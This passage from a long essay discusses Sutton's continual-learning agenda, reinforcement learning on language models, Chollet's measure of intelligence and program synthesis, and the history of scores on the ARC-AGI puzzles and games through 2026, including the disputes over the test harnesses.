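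OaK also gives every weight its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts based on how accurate its predictions are. Weights that hold reliable knowledge could then change slowly while others change fast. In a 2025 version of the talk, Sutton said that some parts of OaK would be finished if deep networks could learn continually, and that he had many ideas but no specific proposal for another. OaK is therefore closer to a research plan than to a system that anyone could test against a language model.

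Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue this work. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, can draw 700 watts. The company was then in its earliest stages.

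David Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion (Cooley, *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing*, 2026). The company will train its systems on Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors in Google's data centres (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that learns everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs in a world built to teach it, without pretraining or imitation.

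That would be a good test of Sutton's claim, but the company appears to have published no results yet. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the people the company hired in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the system that needed human games to get started.

*David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that a company called Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had discovered for itself, and that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of working in a computer terminal. This one small result suggests that a model can find useful training data without people choosing it. However, a terminal is a far smaller environment than the world Sutton has in mind, and it responds instantly.

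### Reinforcement learning on top of language models

Since 2024, most successes in learning from experience have come from systems built on language models, which Sutton considers a poor foundation. AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning method. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of gold, though some solutions took days of computation.

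The Chinese company DeepSeek then achieved large gains by applying RL to ordinary written answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a pretrained model that the company trained with RL without first giving it worked examples to imitate. A program checked the final answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also learned, without being shown how, to write much longer solutions and recheck its own steps.

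DeepSeek's training method has no value function. It has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the scores:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how much more or less likely training makes every token in that attempt. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. A useless step in a correct solution gets the same credit as the decisive step, a problem that temporal-difference learning could in principle avoid.

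If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This is why Patel thinks pretraining matters. He told Sutton that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, which is 20 tokens long, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A network that chooses tokens at random would find the answer once in $10^{100}$ attempts. If pretraining raises the probability of each correct token to 0.5, the model finds the answer about once in a million attempts. At 0.9, it succeeds 12% of the time.

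Sutton replied that prior knowledge must be knowledge of something, and that pretraining doesn't define the right thing to say. But the reward defines it afterwards, and checking the final answer shows which of the model's habits were useful, wherever they came from. An agent without pretraining would need another way to get its first rewards, such as a long series of tasks that starts with very easy ones. Ineffable's purpose-built world may be meant to provide this.

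### Whether the training adds new abilities

Sutton could still argue that RL only brings out what the model had already absorbed from human text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave the same problems to models before and after RL and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds.

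An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves the first problem in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

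Longer training can have a different effect. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however many times it tried. The gains tended to be largest where the original had been weakest. The limit Yue and colleagues found may therefore apply only to the training runs they examined, not to RL on language models in general.

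The question also becomes less meaningful as $k$ grows. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof that exists. If an ability would appear only once in a trillion attempts, nobody could have used it before training, so it is reasonable to call it new.

### Learning that lasts

Sutton's best point is still that an agent needs to learn from correction during use. He told Patel that people become useful in a job because they learn about particular clients and colleagues, and that nobody could have taught them all of this beforehand. He calls this the big world hypothesis, meaning that the world is too large for any agent to learn everything in advance. Companies train new models every few months and can include lessons from earlier use, but this won't teach a model how the people in one office like their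 invoices.

The usual substitute is to keep the information as text, either in notes that a harness saves or in months of messages that stay in the context, the text a model can read at once. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that an agent may adapt by any means, including through its context. But in the interview, Sutton said that in a continual learning system the information "just goes into the weights".

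Notes clearly help in some settings, such as GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but a context fills up. An office worker who reads and listens for eight hours a day, at 2,000 words an hour, takes in a million tokens in about nine weeks. Models also don't use everything in a long context equally well. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Newer models handle long texts better, but some of what people learn at work, such as a feel for when a client is annoyed, may be hard to write down at any length.

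Another problem with changing the weights is that training a network on something new often overwrites what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most specific to the new facts. It learned about as much, but its score fell by only 11%.

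A model can also help produce its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write out what followed from it, and then train on what it had written. RL rewarded the versions that led to better answers after this training. The model then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

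Both methods start with a pretrained language model. If either worked through months of real use in a leading model, it would answer Sutton's main objection without the new foundation he thinks necessary, and the moderate claim would be right. The published tests are much shorter and easier.

Sutton is confident that his own approach will solve the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models cover only about a quarter of what intelligence involves. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and expects to cure it with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a few of the units that contribute least to a network. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested this method in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two new kinds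 of image. With ordinary training, accuracy on the current task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task. Continual backpropagation prevented the decline.

That experiment measured whether a network could still learn something new, not whether it remembered its earlier tasks. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton considers forgetting and the gradual loss of learning ability central faults of current systems. He has published much stronger evidence that the loss of learning ability can be fixed than that forgetting can.

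## Chollet's theory of intelligence and the case for program synthesis

François Chollet cares less than Sutton about whether an agent keeps learning for as long as it runs, and more about how little experience it needs before it can do something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what the system already knew, how much it had practised, and how far the tasks differed from its practice.

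Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize contest with Chollet. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect any two places as the need arises.

### A ratio for intelligence

Chollet's full formula covers every task in the scope and every way of training for it, and gives more weight to the more valuable tasks. A simplified version is

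$$\text{intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{S\times G}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the skill the system reaches, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it had at the start, $E$ is the relevant information it gained from practice, and $G$ is the generalization difficulty, which depends only on the task and the practice. Chollet defines $P$, $E$ and $G$ using program lengths. The information in a solution is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. $P$ is the fraction of that length that the system's starting knowledge saves, and $G$ is the share of the solution still missing from the shortest program that handles the practice perfectly.

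Imagine two people, Mara and Tom, who each win 80% of their games in a tournament of a new board game. Mara had played ten games beforehand, while Tom had played 10,000, which covered nearly every position that came up. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Learner | $S$ | $G$ | $P$ | $E$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Tom | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

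Mara and Tom have the same tournament results, but Mara's ratio is over 12 times Tom's, and she would probably cope better if the rules changed. If an expert had written the winning strategy into a program, the program's $P$ would be 1, the maximum, which would lower its ratio however well it played.

The result depends heavily on how an assessor counts prior knowledge. If a system reaches a skill of 0.9 on a puzzle, with $G$ at 0.5 and $E$ at 0.1, the ratio is 2.25 when the assessor puts prior knowledge at 0.1 and 0.9 when the assessor puts it at 0.4, even though the system's behavior is the same. The assessor can't calculate the right figure, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that anyone knows how to measure generalization. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) questions whether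 human minds work with priors at all.

This is most awkward when comparing people with models. An adult who solves a new puzzle from three examples has had decades of practice with objects and counting. If that counts as prior knowledge, so does a language model's pretraining, and the model has read far more than any adult. If only the three examples count, the model may well do better in the comparison. Chollet's practical answer was to design puzzles that need only what nearly everyone learns in childhood, such as counting and basic geometry. ARC Prize now also counts how many actions people and models take to solve a puzzle game, which measures experience with the game but not what each player knew beforehand.

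A correct answer doesn't show that a system has acquired a skill, since it may have found the answer without the general rule. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore tests whether a solver can reuse its inferred rule in closely related applications.

### Language models as stores of programs

In 2024, Chollet described a language model as a "database of skill programs". A skill program is a function that gives suitable responses to some class of situations, such as translating a sentence into French. On his account, training stores an enormous number of these functions in the network. The network has too few parameters to store them all separately, so it builds many of them from pieces of others, and this reuse lets it generalize a little. A prompt works like a database query, which retrieves one or more stored programs and applies them to the input.

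This account explains why scaling raises exam scores so much. A larger model trained on more text stores more programs, so its scores rise even if it gets no better at writing new ones.

Chollet's evidence included the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw", and a shift of nine turns it into "ljc". Knoop and Chollet report that models could handle the shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. They found the same with a riddle that says how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than Alice has, because Alice is also his sister. Models solved this with familiar numbers but failed with unfamiliar ones. Somebody who understood the cipher or the riddle would find every number equally easy, so the failures are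 good evidence that those models relied on stored patterns.

Chollet expected the fault to persist because he thinks transformers are excellent at one kind of abstraction but badly suited to another, and that more training data won't change this. The first kind is comparing things by how close they are on a continuous scale, as when a person recognises a cat in a photograph. The second is finding an exact match of structure, as when a programmer notices that an invoice and a football league table need the same calculation.

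Chollet overstated the case when he said that models can't adapt to "the slightest amount of novelty". By his own account, they can combine pieces of old programs. He gave no way to tell in advance how much novelty such combinations can handle, so a defender of the theory can explain any success by saying that the model must have stored something similar. It is hard to describe a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as retrieval, unless a long enough series of retrievals amounts to reasoning.

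Chollet has since changed his account of newer systems. In a talk summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path*, he called 2024 a turning point because AI systems had begun to adapt their state while working on unfamiliar problems. His retrieval account therefore fits models that answer immediately much better than it fits the reasoning models and agents of 2026.

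### Program synthesis on a small puzzle

Chollet wants a machine that writes a new program when it has none that fits. Program synthesis, as Fitzgerald (2020), in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, defines it, means automatically finding a program that implements a given specification. In an ARC puzzle, the specification is a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is a much smaller invented puzzle, in which numbers stand for colours and 0 is an empty cell:

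$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the synthesizer has five basic operations, which researchers call a domain-specific language:

- flip the grid left to right
- flip it top to bottom
- turn it 90 degrees clockwise
- change every 1 to a 2
- erase every 3

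The synthesizer first tries each operation alone. None works, because only the fourth produces a 2, and it leaves the 2 in the wrong corner. The synthesizer then runs all 25 two-step programs on the examples. The table shows three of them, with a slash between the rows of each grid.

| Program | First example | Second example | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip top to bottom, change 1 to 2 | 0 0 / 2 0 | 0 0 / 0 2 | No |
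| Turn clockwise, change 1 to 2 | 0 2 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 2 | No |
| Flip left to right, change 1 to 2 | 0 2 / 0 0 | 2 0 / 0 0 | Yes |

Turning the grid fits the first example, so the second is needed to rule it out. The only other two-step program that fits makes the same two changes in the opposite order, which gives the same result on any grid.

Longer programs fit as well. Adding "erase every 3" makes no difference to the examples, because neither contains a 3. But suppose the test grid does:

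$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two-step program outputs 3 2 / 2 0, and the three-step program outputs 0 2 / 2 0. Both fit the examples equally well, so the synthesizer selects the shorter one and returns 3 2 / 2 0.

A common reason for this preference is the minimum description length principle, which chooses the program $M$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $D$:

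$$M^{*}=\arg\min_{M}\big[L(M)+L(D\mid M)\big]$$

$L(M)$ is the length of the program, and $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of whatever the program fails to explain. Choosing two operations from five takes about 4.6 bits. Storing the two output grids, which have eight cells in total and four possible colours per cell, would take 16 bits and would not help with the test grid.

The synthesizer needed only two examples, and its rule works on a grid of any size. Training a neural network from scratch to do this reliably would take far more examples.

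### Too many programs

However, the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Agemo's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1* quotes an estimate that even a very simple language for ARC puzzles would have 100 to 200 operations. The table assumes 150 operations and a computer that tests a million programs a second.

| Steps | Possible programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,500 | 0.02 seconds |
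| 4 | 506 million | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 11 trillion | 132 days |
| 8 | 256 quadrillion | 8,100 years |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 183 million years |

Knoop and Chollet propose using a neural network to narrow the search, much as a chess player uses intuition to choose which few moves to calculate in detail. If a network picked the five most promising operations at each step, only 9.8 million ten-step programs would remain, and testing them all would take about ten seconds.

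The network's mistakes would compound, though. If the right operation is among its five choices 90% of the time, independently at each step, the search will include the full ten-step solution only 35% of the time. LeCun's argument about tokens uses the same arithmetic, but the synthesizer can detect a failed search, because no program fits the examples. It can then search again with ten choices at each step, which would take just under three hours.

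Chollet also wants the system to keep a growing library of useful pieces of code, as programmers do. If the system saves a ten-step program as a new operation, later searches can use it in a single step. Sutton's OaK agent would make long plans manageable in much the same way.

### Ndea

Chollet left Google to found the company Ndea with Knoop, as The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reported. Ndea's launch text, reproduced by the job board Zero G Talent, compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in about 2012 and calls the two methods "equally important" for AGI.

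Ndea's plan now sounds more radical. According to the podcast-summary service Summify, Chollet has said that Ndea is rebuilding machine learning. It would replace a neural network's millions of adjustable numbers with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, found by a method he calls "symbolic descent". He expects such models to need much less data and to generalize better.

Finding them will be hard because ordinary training reduces the loss in tiny steps by following its slope. Replacing "flip" with "turn" in a symbolic program changes the whole output at once, which leaves no slope to follow. Ndea appears not to have published any results or an explanation of how symbolic descent solves this problem. *Ndea*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, lists a team of 15 and the company's goals. The company also makes a podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, in which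 other researchers discuss their papers on program synthesis.

### What search can do without a neural network

The best recent evidence about symbolic search comes from outside Ndea. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network. It uses an evolutionary search, guided in part by pattern detectors written in ordinary code, to look for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples.

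AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second series, from which the designers had removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger compare this with the three best entries of 2025, which scored about as well on hidden puzzles but cost over 5,000 times as much. The comparison slightly favors AlexNot, because anyone can study the public puzzles while designing a system.

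Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won in 2025. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, higher than either system alone, which supports Chollet's view that the two methods complement each other. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a much higher score, 87.22%, for a system of coding agents built on an open language model from the Qwen family. AlexNot therefore supports the claim that search takes little compute much better than it supports the claim that search without a language model leads to AGI. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

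A version called AlexNot-ODE recovers known equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements, so the method is not limited to grids. But in all these tasks, a program can test its candidates against data. There is no such test for whether a letter has become more tactful, and Chollet would leave that kind of judgment to the neural half of his system.

### Language models that write and test programs

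The main objection to Chollet's case for a successor is that language models can write, test and revise candidate programs themselves, as Frieder's agents do.

Ryan Greenblatt tried a simple version in 2024. GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle, and a checker kept those that fitted the examples. Knoop and Chollet objected that this was close to brute force, whereas a person thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks those. Accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs, and they estimated that beating the contest would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

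Newer systems improve their programs as they learn more, instead of making thousands of independent guesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of a puzzle game as a program, test it against everything that had happened in the game so far, and use it to plan their moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its weights, though the researchers reran the games it had done badly on and kept the better score.

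GPT-6 Astra goes further when it can run code. ARC Prize reports that in a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It later wrote others to handle combat, predict where patrols would move, and check its predictions against what it observed. These programs resemble the growing library that Chollet wanted, although the model built them for a single game.

Chollet was right that searching for programs works well on these puzzles, but a pretrained language model now does much of that search, which counts against the strong claim. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) instead argues that the model's use of symbols vindicates his own research programme. Both readings are possible because the solution is a symbolic program written by a neural network.

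Chollet insists that coding agents are not what he means by program synthesis, because they add a layer to a language model instead of replacing it. His remaining argument is that they learn inefficiently. A coding agent may infer a rule from two examples, but only after pretraining on trillions of tokens, which he counts as prior knowledge in his ratio. Ndea could greatly strengthen this argument by building a system that matches coding agents on unfamiliar problems after learning from a small fraction of their data.

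## What the ARC puzzles have shown, 2019 to 2026

Chollet tests his case against language models with the ARC puzzles, the first of which he published in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence. According to ARC Prize's history of the contest, he hypothesised that existing approaches could not easily beat them. His prediction is easier to check than most sceptical ones because he chose the task himself, kept some of the puzzles secret, and now has seven years of scores to compare with it. He and his colleagues have since added two harder tests, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

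### Puzzles made of coloured grids

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The grids are up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver's score is the share of puzzles it answers exactly right. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers' technical report for the latest test.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, or rules in which a shape stands for something else. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The organisers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained participants to make sure that people could solve every one, though this doesn't mean that a typical person gets them all right.

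The organisers publish some puzzles and hold others back. Contest entries run offline on fully private puzzles. To test a company's model, the organisers have to send puzzles to the company's servers, so they use a separate "semi-private" set.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and in later ones the player has to combine what they have learned so far.

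The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also wanted every game to be new, and considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They had software press buttons at random for a million steps to check that luck alone would not get a player past the first level.

The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. Only actions in the game count, so a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each one without lowering its score.

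The baseline is demanding. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, while the winner of that year's contest scored about 20% with a brute-force search over hand-written operations. GPT-4o still scored only 5% in 2024. The technical report *ARC-AGI-2* notes that developers had scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. The models' scores on school and professional exams rose enormously over those years, so the puzzles measured something that pretraining wasn't providing.

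The ARC Prize contest began in 2024 with $1 million in prize money. Chollet wanted to steer research back towards general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. During that year's contest the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of the gain came from test-time training, in which a program adjusts a network's parameters using the examples in a puzzle before the network answers.

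In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, but that alone doesn't explain the jump in scores, since each puzzle has its own rule.

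Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, but in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he guessed that it searched through possible chains of written reasoning until it found one that worked. He regarded this as a kind of program search guided by deep learning, which he had been recommending.

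AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 less than a year after its release. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, by training a 4-billion-parameter network on many artificial puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI would need new ideas. That December, the startup Poetiq used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

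The organisers suspect that training had prepared leading models for both tests, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be very unlike its training data. As evidence, the organisers cite Google's Gemini 3, which wrote that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. This is the ARC colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or any colours. Gemini 3 had evidently been trained on ARC data, though this doesn't show how much the data helped.

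### From below 1% to 99.9%

The games in ARC-AGI-3 were meant to be much harder to prepare for, and at first no model could play them. The table gives the main scores since the launch. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Official | 0.51% | – |
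| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% | – |

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, its symbolic models of the games included a shorthand it had invented to track the game and plan moves. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% for about half that cost, because it worked out the games faster and needed fewer moves.

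### The dispute over the harness

In July, Bigio and Sanders were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

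With two settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. One setting kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized a record that had grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning.

Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings available to every customer if testers report them and the cost. ARC Prize's provider adapter for Astra does the same thing as OpenAI's two settings.

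Other teams built far more elaborate harnesses. Schema, from Zeng and colleagues, has the model decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter before writing the game's rules as a program. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must predict the result of each batch of moves it submits, so each batch tests a prediction. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 85.1% at under $20 per game. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its harnesses raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

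These results are weaker evidence than results on the hidden games, because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness. With the same official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the hidden ones, so the public games are also easier. It is also hard to tell which part of a complicated harness raises the score. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) acknowledges this problem with his earlier agent, which combined three ideas.

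Memory seems to account for much of the gain. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that records everything in a log file and lets the agent search it. PRO-LONG, the research behind it, achieved similar scores to Schema and another specialised harness with about a fifth as many tokens. An agent that can look up what it has already tried may therefore need little software designed for these games.

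Astra's 99.9% is the better figure for judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember what they were thinking one move ago, and a test that removes this memory from a model measures something else. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, since every model gets the same treatment. The provider adapter's drawback is that outsiders can see that the preserved reasoning helps but can't read it.

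### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24% a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold nobody had reached in the two previous contests. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, ahead of Chen. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

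These scores are impressive because the entries had to run offline on modest hardware. Frieder's system, one of the top-ranked entries, is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, the parameters would take up about 352 gigabytes, but the four processors available for ARC-AGI-2 have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. To make the model fit, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter.

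On ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its ideas about the rules with short series of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after its context fills up. Besides its 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, the system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, without training on the test games. Frieder attributes this to many small choices rather than any single component.

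When ARC Prize (2026) awarded its mid-contest prizes for ARC-AGI-3, the Tufa Labs entry also ran on an open model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6. Chollet set up the contest to encourage alternatives to language models, but at least some of the leading entries at that point used language models.

One result does favour his view that researchers should look elsewhere. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 2,300 times as many parameters. The small network scored less than half as much as Frieder's system but more than the winner of the 2025 contest.

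### Whether the results refute Chollet

In 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 existed, Chollet shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five after seeing systems begin to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

His narrower prediction, that more pretraining alone would not produce this ability, has held up well. The organisers report that as of March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first. Scores rose only when developers added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length.

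The results support his account of what intelligence requires. They count against his claim that language models are an "off-ramp" on the way to building it, because the network that writes and tests the programs was first trained to predict text.

He could reply that developers trained their models for the games, so their scores don't meet the condition he set in 2024. Once ARC Prize had published 25 games, a company could generate thousands more in the same style, and OpenAI has not shown that it didn't do this. Such training could explain part of the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two general settings, because the model's parameters stayed the same. Sol could already learn much more about a new game than its official score suggested.

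When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score then rose from 0.51% to 99.9% in a little over five months.

Real progress can still leave a large gap. The organisers' technical report argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. The games provide exact feedback, since the player moves to a new level after winning. But they were meant to make prior knowledge useless, so Astra's success counts against the claim that models need such knowledge, unless its training included many similar games. The games don't test what a model can do without exact feedback, or whether it retains what it learns for months.

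### A fourth test

The ARC Prize team now accepts that leading models can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. In its December announcement, it cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and said such work draws on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 does, namely setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. ARC-AGI-4, planned for the first quarter of 2027, will instead target the "invention gap", the organisers' term for tasks that need a new idea rather than a new use of known ones.

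The organisers change the test whenever models do well on it. Critics may complain about this, but the technical report for ARC-AGI-3 openly acknowledges it, because the series is meant to measure whatever gap is left between AI and people. That is a sensible way to design tests. Models also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at first, but since each new version is aimed at the remaining gap, a low score on it is weak evidence about whether language models can ever do the task.

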